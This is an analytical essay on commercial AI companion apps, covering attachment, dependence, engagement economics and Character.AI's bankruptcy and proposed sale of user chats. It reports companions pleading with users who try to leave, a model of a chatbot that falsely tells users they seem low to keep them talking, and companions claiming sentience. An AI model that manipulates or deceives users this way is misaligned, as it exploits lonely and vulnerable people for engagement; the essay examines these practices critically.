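# Dependence, exploitation and disillusionment in commercial AI companionship

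## AI companions and the three risks

An AI companion is a conversational AI system that a company sells, or that people use, mainly to meet social needs such as friendship, romance or comfort. Unlike an assistant, it has no particular task to finish. De Freitas (2026), in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, adds that companions respond with empathy while assistants stay neutral, and that their makers build them to sustain a long-term bond. Some users form such a bond, and companies earn money from it. This exposes users to three risks. They may become dependent on the companion, the company may exploit them, and they may suffer or lose trust when they find that the companion is not what it seemed.

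### How a companion works

An AI companion is built on a language model, a program that has learned from a very large amount of text to predict which words are likely to come next. On its own, the model has no lasting character and keeps nothing from one conversation to the next. A companion app adds a persona, a written description of who the model should sound like, and a store of facts and messages from earlier chats. When the user sends a message, the app typically combines the persona, some of the stored facts, the recent conversation and the new message into one text, which the model continues with a reply. Many apps can also speak the reply in a synthetic voice or show an animated avatar saying it.

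The persona can be short. In Chaiverse's *Prompt Guiding Explained*, a developer guide from the makers of Chai, a character consists of a name, a personality description and a sample conversation, and a single model can serve as the "engine" for millions of characters. Chai has about 5 million user-written characters. The companion a user knows is therefore a combination of parts, and the company controls most of them. If it replaces the model, the same persona and memories can produce a noticeably different companion. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) describes companions as precarious attachment figures because an update can alter the personality, the company can remove a feature without warning, and the whole platform can shut down.

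Replika, which the US company Luka created in 2017, gives each user one long-term companion. According to Vodafone's guide to the app, the user chooses the companion's appearance and voice, writes its backstory, sets traits such as "confident" or "caring", and then steers it by voting its replies up or down. The app usually remembers the user's favourite books and hobbies and the friends and family they mention, and users can look through what it has stored, according to Replika's *Profile Information*. The replies come from a mix of Luka's own language models, other companies' models and scripted dialogue, according to Replika's help pages. Users can make the companion a confidant, therapist, romantic partner or mentor, according to Italy's data protection authority, the Garante privacy (2025), which fined Luka €5 million over its handling of personal data.

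In 2026 Luka rebuilt the product as Replika 2.0, with lifelike 3D avatars and live video calls. Replika's website puts the number of users at more than 42 million, while De Freitas gives 2.5 million. The larger number probably includes everyone who ever signed up. Basic text chat is free. Internet Matters, a British online safety organisation, lists the version that adds voice calls and lets the user make the Replika a romantic partner at £68.99 a year. Hwb's *Replika*, a Welsh Government guide for families, explains that users earn "coins" by logging in daily and mostly buy "gems" with real money, and that they can spend either in the app's shop on clothes or personality traits for the companion.

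Character.AI offers many characters rather than a single companion. Hwb's Welsh guide *Character.AI* explains that anyone can write a character and anyone else can talk to it. Some characters are original, and others imitate real people or fictional figures. Characters draw on recent chats, and users can choose facts for them to remember permanently. Users can also call a character or put several in a group chat. The service is mostly free, with a subscription for faster replies and extra features. People may use it to improvise a detective story with characters that strangers wrote, or to talk to the same boyfriend character every night.

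The company behind Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), it told users that it would wind the platform down if no suitable buyer appeared. The company's notice of 2 December, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), names Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC as the buyer, with a bid of over $32 million. The court will consider the sale on 7 and 8 December. If it approves, adult users' accounts, characters and chat histories will pass to the new owner, but the accounts of users under 18 will not.

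### Commercial, community-driven and indirect

Both products are commercial in the sense used by the philosopher Henry Shevlin. His paper *All too human?* uses the term "social AI" for conversational systems whose primary purpose is to meet social needs, and sorts them by who makes them and how people use them. Companies develop commercial social AI and market it as a source of friendship or romance. Hobbyists make community-driven social AI, often using openly available models such as Meta's LLaMA series. It rarely attracts as many users, has fewer safeguards and gets less scrutiny. Indirect social AI includes systems that people use for company although their makers designed them for another purpose, such as tutoring or life coaching.

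General-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT belong in the indirect group. In 2024, Shevlin thought ChatGPT was poorly suited to a lasting relationship because it could retain only a limited amount of a long dialogue. That objection has weakened because ChatGPT can now draw on past conversations.

Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* that people commonly start getting emotional support from chatbots by accident. For example, a worker asks for help with a tense email, complains about the colleague who will receive it, and gets a sympathetic answer. Part of their evidence is an analysis of a Reddit community for people with AI companions, many of whom had not been looking for one. The forum shows how some of these relationships began, but it leaves out people who had a similar exchange and thought no more about it.

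Shi and colleagues also cite a nationally representative US survey in which around 25% of users said they had turned to AI for emotional support, and company reports that put such conversations at about 3% of all interactions with ChatGPT and Claude. The two figures are compatible if many people do this occasionally. Neither gives the number of people who treat an assistant as a friend. Someone who opens ChatGPT every night for comfort, unlike someone who complains once about a colleague, has acquired a companion, whatever OpenAI designed it for. That person could lose as much as a Replika user if ChatGPT changed.

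### Playful and sincere belief

Users also differ in what they believe about the system. Anthropomorphism means attributing human thoughts or feelings to something that is not human. Shevlin calls it "unironic" when the person is sincere and "ironic" when they do not mean it literally, as when a reader discusses the motives of a character in a novel. Shevlin suggests that a user who is convinced Replika loves them back is at greater risk of putting it ahead of human friends than one who treats it as an interactive video game. Many people probably fall somewhere between the two, and Shevlin allows for a continuum.

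Shevlin reads many users' reports as leaning towards sincerity, and points to their distress when Replika suspended erotic roleplay in early 2023. One user said that the company had taken away "my best friend". Grief is weak evidence of belief, though, because people also cry over deaths in novels. Monti and colleagues (2026), writing about Replika in *Ethics and Information Technology*, note that people apply social rules to technology without consciously believing that it is human. Colombatto and Fleming, whom Shevlin also cites, asked people directly about belief, and two-thirds of respondents agreed at least partly that ChatGPT was conscious.

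According to Replika's help page on sentience, the system is not sentient but may claim to be. Users who never open that page may see only the system's claim that it is sentient.

### Why people bond with companions

The tendency to confide in chat programs is much older than language models. Students confided in ELIZA, a very simple program that Joseph Weizenbaum developed at MIT in the mid-1960s.

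De Freitas explains the bonds people form now through attachment theory. The theory began as an account of the tie between infants and their carers, and psychologists later extended it to adults. According to the theory, people under stress seek out a figure they see as reliable or protective. The bond has four features: people try to stay close to the figure, suffer when they lose it, turn to it for comfort, and gain enough security from it to get on with the rest of their lives.

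De Freitas finds signs of all four markers among companion users. In an interview study of 14 Replika users, some kept the app open while they worked and others chatted at lunch or before bed. In a survey that De Freitas and colleagues ran, Replika users rated their companion as closer than anyone except a family member, whereas ChatGPT users in a similar study ranked ChatGPT below every human relationship. The contrast suggests a product built for companionship creates a closer bond, although people who want closeness may also be more likely to choose Replika. The evidence for the fourth marker is the weakest. Some studies found that companion use was associated with better connections elsewhere, but De Freitas concedes that they rarely compared companion use with other kinds of support.

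The paper calls AI companions "hyper attachment objects" because they combine qualities that other targets of attachment have only in part. A celebrity does not answer, and a friend who does also sleeps, gets bored and sometimes disapproves. An AI companion replies at any hour, appears to understand, and tends to affirm whatever the user feels.

The other half of the account concerns caregiving. People want to protect and comfort someone who seems distressed, and a companion can sound distressed. Researchers who audited five major companion platforms found appeals such as "I exist solely for you, remember?" when users tried to leave. De Freitas argues that such messages make leaving harder because the user would both give up a source of comfort and seem to abandon someone in need.

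Pets and people also need care, as De Freitas's own comparison table acknowledges, so De Freitas goes too far in describing this pull on the caregiving motive as largely absent from other objects of attachment. The more important difference is that a company controls whether the appeal appears and may earn money when users stay longer. The appeals kept people talking for longer, but the psychological mechanism remains a hypothesis. De Freitas leaves it to future experiments to establish how far feelings of responsibility explain what happens to users.

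### Dependence, exploitation and disillusionment

De Freitas holds that attachment to an AI companion can be beneficial and that the aim should be to prevent its dysfunctional forms. This requires distinguishing some conditions that are easy to confuse.

Attachment is an emotional bond. A widower who looks forward to telling his Replika about his day, and would miss it, is attached. Heavy use means spending a lot of time with a companion. A student might write adventure stories with Character.AI characters for four hours a day all summer, then drop the app when term starts without missing it. Emotional dependence means relying on a companion for emotional needs in a way that is hard to reduce and causes distress or impairment. A person who has tried to cut down, cannot settle at night without the companion and has stopped seeing friends would fit that description.

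Real cases are harder to classify. In the interview study of 14 Replika users, four reported feeling "deeply connected and attached" or even addicted, a grouping that combines a possibly harmless bond with a possible disorder. Shevlin cites another user who "needed" Replika because they were about to harm themselves and had no "real people" to talk to. This user may have been dependent, or may have been taking the only help available. Shevlin uses the case to illustrate both the danger and the benefit for isolated people. *"Death" of a Chatbot* mentions reports of users who continue despite distress, and these come closer to the definition of dependence. Estimates of how common dependence is will depend on surveys and chat records, and on where researchers set the threshold.

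Exploitation means taking unfair advantage of a person, here by profiting from a user's vulnerability or dependence. Profit alone does not prove exploitation, because every company that sells comfort profits from somebody's need. Philosophers also disagree about what makes an advantage unfair. In *Cruel companionship*, Muldoon and Parke (2025) argue that AI companions in general exploit loneliness and turn intimacy into a commodity.

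Disillusionment is the distress or loss of trust a user feels on finding that the companion is not what it seemed. Something as small as the companion forgetting a name can prompt it. So can companion loss, which occurs when an update, a new rule or a closure ends a companion or markedly changes it. Companion loss is separate from disillusionment, because a user who always understood what Replika was can mourn it without feeling deceived.

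Each risk can occur without the others. A hobbyist who runs a companion on a home computer, using a free model, and cannot get through an evening without it is dependent, though nobody is making money from it. A newly bereaved person who buys gems in the first week, after the companion has pleaded for attention, has hardly had time to become dependent but may well have a complaint of exploitation. A casual Character.AI user who discovers that a favourite character greets everyone with the same affectionate lines may feel foolish and disillusioned and close the app for good, but has lost very little.

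The risks can also combine. A subscriber who relies on a companion every night will find it hard to refuse a higher price, and will be hurt more than a casual user if an update makes the companion unrecognisable. A subscriber who loses faith in the companion may stop depending on it, or may keep paying for something they no longer trust. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) identifies two traits that make these outcomes more likely, though it presents its account of causes and effects as speculative. One is that the relationship has no natural endpoint, such as a friend moving away, and the other is that the company can withdraw the product.

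## When a user's dependence is profitable

A company has some reason to want users who cannot do without their companion, because a relationship with no natural endpoint can bring in money for years. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) write in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* that advertising, subscriptions and in-app purchases all benefit when users engage for longer. This seems only partly true, because every hour of conversation also uses computing power that the company must pay for, and whether the hour is profitable depends on how the company charges.

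### What a subscriber is worth

Lifetime value is the profit a company expects from one user before that user leaves. It depends heavily on churn, the share of users who leave in a given period. Suppose a fraction q of the remaining subscribers cancels every month. Everyone pays for the first month, a fraction 1 − q pays for the second, (1 − q)² for the third, and so on. These fractions add up to 1/q, the average number of months a user stays. With churn of 20% a month, that is five months.

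A flat subscription brings in a price p each month, however much the user talks. If the user talks for h hours and each hour costs the company c in computing, the monthly profit is p − c·h, and the lifetime value is

(p − c·h)/q

In an invented example, a company charges $10 a month, computing costs $0.05 an hour, a user talks for 20 hours a month and monthly churn is 20%. The company makes $9 a month for an average of five months, a lifetime value of $45. If the user's hours rise to 60 and nothing else changes, the monthly profit falls to $7 and the lifetime value to $35. But if the user has also become attached, and attachment halves churn to 10%, the average stay rises to ten months and the lifetime value to $70.

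A flat subscription therefore rewards attachment that keeps users from cancelling, but each hour of use costs the company money. In this example, the extra 40 hours pay off only if churn falls below about 15.6%. The most profitable subscriber would be attached but talk fairly little. Someone who talks for 20 hours a month, with churn of 10%, is worth $90. Someone who talks for more than 200 hours a month, or nearly seven hours a day, costs more than the $10 fee, and the company loses more the longer they stay. The company then has a reason to cap messages or charge extra, although its heaviest users may include some of the most dependent.

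Attachment also affects what a company can charge. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers who rely too much on companion chatbots, argues that emotional attachment gives a company's decisions "economic force", because users bear the cost of keeping a relationship they value. Suppose the company in the example raises its price to $15. If casual users then cancel twice as often, the value of each falls from $45 to $35. If attached users who also talk for 20 hours a month keep their churn of 10%, the value of each rises from $90 to $140. A company can also charge for the continuity of the relationship. According to *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality* (2026), Character.AI's paid features include memory, newer models and chats without ads. Memory matters more to someone who has confided in a character for a year than to a new user.

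The formula treats all users as equally likely to leave, which is unrealistic. If half of them have monthly churn of 35% and the other half 5%, overall churn in the first month is still 20%, but the average stay is more than 11 months because the loyal half stay for 20 on average. At $9 a month, each loyal user brings in $180 on average, and each of the others about $26. A company could therefore earn most of its profit from people who rarely leave, some of them dependent and others merely content. The formula also omits the cost of advertising the app, paying staff and developing models, so a company whose users all have a positive lifetime value can still go bankrupt.

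### Advertising and purchases inside the app

Advertising ties income to use. If the company earns a from the ads it shows in an hour of conversation, a user's lifetime value is

(a − c)·h/q

The table compares the invented subscription with two invented advertising rates. The computing cost is $0.05 an hour throughout.

| Source of income | 20 hours, 20% churn | 60 hours, 20% churn | 60 hours, 10% churn |
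|---|---|---|---|
| Subscription at $10 a month | $45 | $35 | $70 |
| Ads earning $0.08 an hour | $3 | $9 | $18 |
| Ads earning $0.03 an hour | −$2 | −$6 | −$12 |

When the ads shown in an hour of use earn more than the computing costs, the company gains from every additional hour, whether or not the user is attached. If they earn less, a devoted user loses the company more money than a casual one. If computing costs then fall far enough, a company that once had reason to let free users leave would profit by keeping them talking.

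Advertising has also reached general-purpose assistants. Ji, Xu and Feng (2026), in *Monetizing Intelligence*, report that OpenAI launched ads in ChatGPT in February 2026 and put the ads' annualised revenue at $1 billion by the end of August. Users could avoid the ads by paying for a higher plan or by accepting fewer free messages a day. The second option fits the formula, since every message costs OpenAI money and a free user who sees no ads brings in no revenue. Muldoon and Parke leave general-purpose models out of their critique of companions because the financial incentives are so different, but advertising narrows that difference for someone who talks to ChatGPT every night.

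Ji and colleagues model a single company that sets the quality, ads and price of each plan together. Better answers make ads more valuable, partly because the system better understands what the user wants. Ads make the answers less useful, because a sponsor may bias the advice or the user may hold back private details. In a survey they cite, 27% of 1,000 US assistant users said that ads would make them less willing to use personalisation. This reluctance could matter more for a companion, which is of little use as a confidant if the user stops confiding in it.

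In the model, advertising can pay for useful service to people who would otherwise get none. But the plans in the middle get worse, and because subscribers then have a poorer alternative, the company can charge them more for the same ad-free service. A moderate limit on ads can therefore serve consumers better than either a ban or no limit. *Mechanism Design for Ad-Supported Platforms* (2026) reaches a simpler ranking, in which subscription platforms choose the highest quality and purely ad-funded ones the lowest. Unlike the model by Ji and colleagues, it leaves out the possibility that better content makes ads more valuable.

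In the model of *An Economic Framework for Generative Engines* (2026), heavy advertising raises income now but makes users less likely to stay or to subscribe later. That should give a company that plans for the long term an incentive to limit ads. Attachment would probably weaken that incentive, because a person who is fond of a companion will put up with more ads before leaving.

In-app purchases, such as Replika's gems, bring in more money each month, but average spending per user can mislead. Suppose that of 100 invented users, 95 buy nothing, four spend $5 each and one spends $200. The average is $2.20, but one person supplies 91% of the money, so the company has a strong reason to design its shop for that person. *Optimizing Monetization Strategies for Generative AI Firms* (2026) cites a 2019 study of mobile games in which higher use led to more purchases. This offers limited support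 for a link between use and spending, but it does not show how unevenly companion users spend, or whether the biggest spenders are dependent or just well off.

Most companies mix these sources of income. De Freitas and colleagues examined six popular companion apps and found that PolyBuzz, Talkie and Chai carried ads, and that all except the wellness app Flourish sold premium extras. A company like Chai can therefore profit both from the hours users spend in its app and from their loyalty.

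Under all these arrangements, income stops when the user leaves, even if the user leaves because their life has improved. A company can therefore profit by prolonging the loneliness it promises to relieve, which Muldoon and Parke call the "engagement-wellbeing paradox". They grant that offering something people value aligns the company's interests with the user's to some extent. The paradox depends on repeated payment. If a user paid $100 once for permanent access, every later conversation would cost the company money, and the company would do best if the user soon found friends and stopped using the app.

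### Rational addiction and limited self-control

This arithmetic doesn't show that a loyal user is worse off. Economists have two main explanations for why people keep returning to something habit-forming, and they lead to different conclusions about the company's profit.

In *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, Becker and Murphy (1988) argue that even strong addictions usually involve planning ahead. In their model, past use builds up a stock that fades with time and affects how much a person gains from using the product again. The full price of each use is the money paid plus the value of any later harm or benefit. A person is potentially addicted if using more now leads them to use more in future, which happens when past use raises the appeal of the next use by more than it raises the full price.

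Becker and Murphy list "other people" among the things people become addicted to, so their model extends easily to AI companions. Months of shared jokes might make tonight's conversation better than the first one, while neglected friendships are among the harms a user would weigh against it. When past use strongly increases the desire for more, the model has a tipping point. Use falls to zero below that point and keeps rising above it, perhaps to a high and steady level. A divorce or a death can push someone over the tipping point, and the habit may then outlast the distress. A widow who turned to a companion in the first months of grief could still be talking to it every night years later.

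Critics of an earlier version of the theory objected that it implied addicts are happy, when many are miserable. Becker and Murphy reply that people often become addicted because they are unhappy, and would be even unhappier without what they are addicted to. They also explain why people quit abruptly without appealing to weak will, since a rational person may accept a large short-term loss for a larger long-term gain. If their theory holds for companion users, a company can profit from dependence without making users worse off by their own standards.

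The conclusion changes if people fail to carry out their own plans. In models of limited self-control, people consume more today than they would have chosen in advance. Suppose a late-night chat gives a user 10 points of comfort but takes away 14 points the next day through tiredness. A user deciding a week ahead would choose to go to bed. On the night itself, the comfort is immediate. If the user gives tomorrow's tiredness only 60% of its full weight, it counts for 8.4 points, less than the comfort, so the user stays up to chat. Each chat also strengthens the habit, which makes the next one harder to resist.

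Users who do not foresee their own dependence are easier to overcharge. In Becker and Murphy's model, rational consumers cut back now if they expect the price to rise later. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) summarises a 2024 model by Triviza in which customers are naive about their habits, and the seller first charges less than the product costs and later charges more. A free companion with a paid upgrade resembles this pattern, though free trials are also an ordinary way to let people find out whether they like something.

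### Evidence from social media and chatbots

Both accounts allow for persistent habits, but a fully rational planner has no use for a device that restricts their own future choices, whereas people who know they lack self-control may want one and even pay for it. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song used this difference in a randomised experiment on social media in 2020, reported in *Digital Addiction* (2021). They recruited about 2,000 American adults through Facebook and Instagram ads, and installed an app on their phones that recorded the time they spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

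One randomly chosen group received $2.50 for every hour by which they reduced their use over three weeks. They cut it by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. After the payments stopped, they still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the control group for the next three weeks, and 12 minutes less for the three weeks after that, as habit formation would produce. The participants had learned about the payments three weeks in advance. Rational planners would have begun cutting back at once to make the later reduction easier, but the participants hardly did. Their response was only 12% of what the economists' model predicted for people who took their habits fully into account. The participants knew about the habit, since they had correctly predicted how long the effect would last, but they largely ignored it when deciding how much to use the apps.

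A second random assignment let some participants set daily time limits on each app, which most could not immediately override. Nobody paid them to use the limits, but 78% set limits that constrained their use and kept those limits to the end. Average use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. Participants were willing to give up $4.20 on average to keep the feature for three weeks. A model of purely rational addiction cannot easily explain why so many people would pay to have fewer choices.

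Combining the results in a model, the economists estimated that self-control problems, which habit makes worse, caused 31% of use, or an average of 48 minutes a day. In *Digital addiction*, a later policy brief, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) put the effect at under 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and over 100 minutes for 13%. They value the loss at roughly $4.62 per person over three weeks, but stress that people can use a product more than they would like and still gain a great deal from it. The participants were volunteers, the pandemic had just begun, and the surveys guided people through setting limits, which probably increased the effect. The 31% estimate also depends on assumptions about how demand responds and how fast habits fade.

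Companion use could differ from these figures in either direction. People stay on social media partly because their friends are there, a reason that doesn't apply to companion apps. But a companion is a particular character with whom the user has a history, and users may grieve its loss in a way they wouldn't grieve the loss of a news feed.

The direct evidence on chatbots is thinner. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) assigned some people to talk to a companion chatbot and others to play word games, then asked them four weeks after the study ended whether they had continued. Sixty-five people in each group answered, and 14 of the chatbot users had continued, compared with 40 of the word-game players. The chatbot was clearly not irresistible to the average newcomer. The result is weaker evidence about people who seek out a companion, and a group of 65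 could easily miss a problem that affects a few users in a hundred.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) came closer to the social media design in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, randomly assigning 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. Two weeks after the experiment, the two-week group reported using AI less than the one-day group. Usage records shared by some participants showed a difference in the same direction, but it was too small and uncertain to distinguish from chance. Most participants used ChatGPT mainly for productivity, so even a firm result would have revealed little about emotional habits.

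### A model of a companion that exaggerates

Economists have begun to model emotional-support chatbots. In *Sweet Little Lies*, Pahuja, Guo and Syed (2026) consider a chatbot rewarded only for keeping the user talking. The chatbot can tell whether the user needs support on a given evening. The user cannot, and talks only if the chance of needing it seems high enough.

Suppose the user needs support on 30% of evenings and will talk only if the chance is at least 50%. Without any message from the chatbot, the user never talks. A truthful chatbot gets a conversation on the 30% of evenings when the user is low. The chatbot can double that by also telling the user that they seem low on 43% of the good evenings. The user then hears this on 60% of all evenings, and it is true half the time, which is just enough to make talking worthwhile. If n is the chance of needing support and x the chance the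 user requires, the best rate of false alarms for the chatbot is

(n/(1 − n))·((1 − x)/x)

Sceptical users get more honest treatment. If the user in the example required a 60% chance, the rate of false alarms would fall from 43% to 29%. Self-knowledge also helps. If users judged for themselves how they were doing and were right three times in four, the rate would fall to 14%.

Pahuja and colleagues conclude that the deception does not reduce the user's payoff. This is true compared with having no chatbot, since the user's average payoff in their example is 0.35 either way. But they treat a truthful chatbot as one the user would ignore. In their own model, the user would do better to act on its messages, and would then get 0.50. The chatbot's exaggeration therefore deprives the user of the entire benefit of honest advice. The model also assumes that users know how often the chatbot exaggerates.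 A user who believed every message could end up worse off than with no chatbot.

The model leaves out prices and computing costs. Its reward for keeping the user talking fits a company whose ads earn more than its computing costs. A company that charges a flat subscription would want the same false alarms only if they also stopped people from cancelling.

### What restrains a company

Users who feel manipulated may leave, which affects subscription and ad income differently. Suppose that a companion begins to plead when users say goodbye, and this raises their use from 20 to 25 hours a month and churn from 20% to 22%. Under the $10 subscription, a user's value falls from $45 to about $40, because the company pays for more computing and loses the customer sooner. With ads that earn $0.08 an hour, a user's value rises from $3 to about $3.40, because the extra hours bring in more than the company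 loses when users leave sooner.

The risk of losing users restrains a company only when users notice the manipulation. De Freitas and colleagues found that a chatbot's forceful replies to a goodbye made people more inclined to quit, whereas messages that arouse curiosity may not provoke resistance. A company that tracks both hours of use and cancellations could learn to drop the forceful messages and keep the subtler ones.

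Legal liability can address harm that users do not notice or act on. In March 2026, in the first of thousands of social media addiction cases to reach trial, a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and Google had designed their platforms negligently and awarded $6 million in damages. That is a small sum for companies of their size, but a thousand such awards would cost $6 billion. Allcott and colleagues think that liability could give platforms a stronger incentive to take account of the harm they do to users. But they note that some features hold attention because people enjoy them and would choose them in advance, while others do so because people cannot resist them in the moment. Both increase the hours people spend on a platform, so a court cannot distinguish the two using a company's usage figures alone.

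Liability and reputation most restrain a company that has money to lose and expects to stay in business for a long time. For an established firm that sells many products, a scandal over its companion app could damage the rest of the business. A small firm that is running out of cash may care more about this month's income than about a lawsuit in three years, and if it goes bankrupt, the people it harmed may recover little.

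Competition could strengthen these restraints if users could tell which companions treat them well and switch to them easily. A subscription company might then advertise a daily time limit, which would reduce its computing costs and attract customers like those who paid for limits in the social media experiment. Starting a rival companion service is also easier than starting a rival social network, because the first user can enjoy a companion even if nobody else has joined.

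People choose a companion before they know whether they will become dependent on it. At that point they can compare price, warmth and appearance, so companies will compete on those. Competition can even make the problem worse. *Algorithmic Content Selection and the Impact of User Disengagement* (2024) models competing recommendation platforms and finds that when one switches to more addictive content, the other may respond by showing fewer ads. The second platform's users then get a more pleasant service and may spend more time on it than before.

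Competition does less to restrain a company once a user has bonded with its companion, because a user who leaves has to start again with a stranger. A right to take one's data to another company would only partly solve this. As *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* points out, copying a profile or a chat log does not necessarily reproduce the companion.

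## What company accounts and product tests show

Companies usually keep secret whether an hour of conversation earns more than it costs, but Character.AI's bankruptcy has made the figures public for one large company. Chai and OpenAI have separately described how their users' behaviour shaped their models.

### Character.AI's accounts

On 13 October 2026, the day after the bankruptcy filing, Character.AI's chief executive, Colin Adams, submitted a sworn declaration to the court in Delaware. *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales* (Rijo, 2026) reports its main figures. About 12 million people used the service each month, and active users averaged about 120 minutes a day on it. In August 2026 the company took in $5.3 million, $2.8 million from subscriptions and $2.5 million from advertising. It still had an operating loss of $8–9 million a month.

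That is about $0.44 in revenue per monthly user, less than the company spent on computing. PYMNTS's *Character.ai Bankruptcy Exposes the High Cost of AI Companionship* (2026) puts computing costs at $56.1 million for January to August, or about $7.0 million a month. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) puts salaries and benefits at $19.7 million over the same months. The table divides each monthly amount by 12 million users.

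| Item | $ million a month | Per monthly user |
|---|---|---|
| Subscriptions, August | 2.8 | $0.23 |
| Advertising, August | 2.5 | $0.21 |
| Computing, January–August average | 7.0 | $0.58 |
| Salaries and benefits, January–August average | 2.5 | $0.21 |
| Operating loss, August | 8–9 | $0.67–0.75 |

The company was cutting costs, so the monthly average could overstate what it spent on computing in August. Rijo reports that computing made up 45% of costs. August's revenue and loss together imply total costs of $13.3–14.3 million. If the 45% share held that month, computing cost $6.0–6.4 million, or $0.50–0.54 per user. On either estimate, the company spent more on computing than it earned from all sources.

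Character.AI also had large legal bills. Koebler (2026), in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, reports that the company partly blamed them but conceded that its business would have been unsustainable without them. The figures support this, since computing and salaries alone cost about 1.8 times August's revenue.

Adams made these statements under oath, which is a reason to trust the totals. But a declaration like this is also meant to justify the bankruptcy and attract buyers, so Adams had reason to stress how devoted the users were. The 120-minute average deserves the most caution. As Rijo points out, the company began restricting users under 18 in October 2025, and it is unclear whether Adams's figures for users and time date from before or after that change. Adams also stated that use "varies widely". If one user in ten spent eight hours a day on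 the app and the rest spent 80 minutes, the average would be exactly 120 minutes. The average is therefore little evidence of how long a typical user talks, and no evidence of how many would find it hard to stop.

### Does engagement pay?

Users spent a great deal of time on Character.AI, but the company went bankrupt, which suggests that engagement isn't profitable. iMagazine's *Character.AI ogłasza upadłość. Miliony użytkowników nie wystarczyły, by opłacić rachunki za AI* (2026) makes this argument, noting that many users pay nothing.

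This is probably right for users who did not subscribe. In August, advertising brought in $2.5 million, while computing cost $6–7 million. Ads would have covered the computing for free users only if those users accounted for less than about 42% of it, and they probably accounted for far more. A free user who talked to a character for hours was therefore probably adding to the company's losses. However, the average cost overstates the cost of one more hour, because some spending, such as training a new model, does not rise with each message.

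If a typical Character.AI subscriber paid about $10 a month, $2.8 million would have come from about 280,000 people, who would have made up 2.3% of monthly users and supplied more than half the revenue. A subscriber who used ten times as much computing as the average user would still have left the company about $4 a month after computing costs. Attachment that led someone to subscribe, and to stay subscribed, was therefore profitable before staff and legal costs. Character.AI's difficulty was that so few of its users subscribed.

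People also pay for other companies' companion apps. PYMNTS put mobile revenue from AI companion apps at $150 million for January to March 2026, over 12 times the total for the same months of 2023. These figures don't show whether the apps are profitable, since a company can increase its revenue quickly while losing money on every user.

Character.AI's advertising revenue rose fivefold between July 2025 and August 2026. Its computing bill fell from $13.8 million a month in 2024 to $10 million in 2025 and about $7 million in 2026. If ad revenue had doubled again and computing costs had halved, ads would have brought in $5 million against a bill of $3.5 million, and long conversations with free users would have become profitable.

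Much of the fall in Character.AI's computing bill could be due to users leaving rather than conversations getting cheaper. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that state attorneys general cited more than 20 million monthly users in an October filing. If Character.AI had that many users in 2025, it spent about $0.50 on computing for each of them that year, slightly less than in 2026.

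### Did losses lead the company to squeeze attached users?

A company that is losing money has a reason to get more from its existing users, and attached users will put up with more before they leave. Character.AI's actions in its last 18 months partly fit this pattern. It introduced ads in mid-2025 and in-app purchases in early 2026, spent more on marketing subscriptions, and renegotiated its revenue-sharing deal with a large advertising firm in March 2026.

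Character.AI also cut costs in ways that users noticed. Adams told the court that the company had moved to cheaper chips and had stopped developing its own large models, instead adapting openly available ones. iMagazine mentions users' complaints about message limits, ads and worse conversations. People who used the service to pass the time had a reason to go elsewhere if a character became duller, but someone who had confided in that character for a year had to accept the change or give the character up.

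Still, these are ordinary measures for an internet company in trouble, and Character.AI seems to have applied them to everyone. The accounts don't show that it set prices, ads or message limits according to how attached a user was, which would be better evidence of exploitation. In-app purchases are the easiest way to take large sums from a few devoted users, but they seem to have earned little. Subscriptions and advertising account for all of August's revenue, so any purchases were either too small to register or counted under one of those two categories. The company also gave up some income when it restricted minors. The accounts are good evidence that Character.AI was under pressure to raise revenue, but they only weakly support the claim that it exploited dependence to do so.

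The next owner will face the same pressure. The winning bid from Smirks and Pangs includes $24.7 million in cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). At August's rate, the business would lose that much in about three months. The company is seeking to sell its assets "free and clear" of existing claims, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), so the buyer may avoid some of the old legal costs, but it will still have to pay for computing.

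The price also roughly indicates what bidders thought the users were worth. The cash comes to about $2 per monthly user, or less than five months of revenue at the August rate. Investors had valued the company at $1 billion in 2023. A bidder who expected to extract large sums from attached users quickly and safely would have offered more. But forced sales fetch low prices, and bidders also had to allow for investigations by dozens of states.

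### The sale of the chats

The buyer would also acquire what users had told their characters. *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the sale as first proposed covered more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of them belonging to minors. It included chats, profiles, IP addresses and the risk scores Character.AI had assigned to users it had flagged. In some chats, people had discussed self-harm, eating disorders or suicidal thoughts with characters presented as therapists or doctors.

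The service needs such records so that its characters can remember earlier conversations with users. The records could also help an unscrupulous owner find the people least able to refuse an offer. For example, a message sent at 4 a.m. about having nobody else to talk to is good evidence of loneliness. In *Character.ai users' chats face a $10m sale to Smirks and Pangs* (2026), Rijo lists the company's advertising network accounts among the assets on sale. There is no evidence that the buyer plans to combine those accounts with the chats.

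Thirty-nine states and the District of Columbia told the court that any sale of Character.AI must address child safety, age checks and privacy. In October, they set nine conditions for anyone who acquired the platform and its data. The standard contract that the company then offered bidders contained none of them, Rijo reports in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (2026). The US Trustee, the Justice Department official who oversees bankruptcies, joined the states in asking for an independent privacy ombudsman. *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026) reports that the judge did not require one but encouraged the company to consider it.

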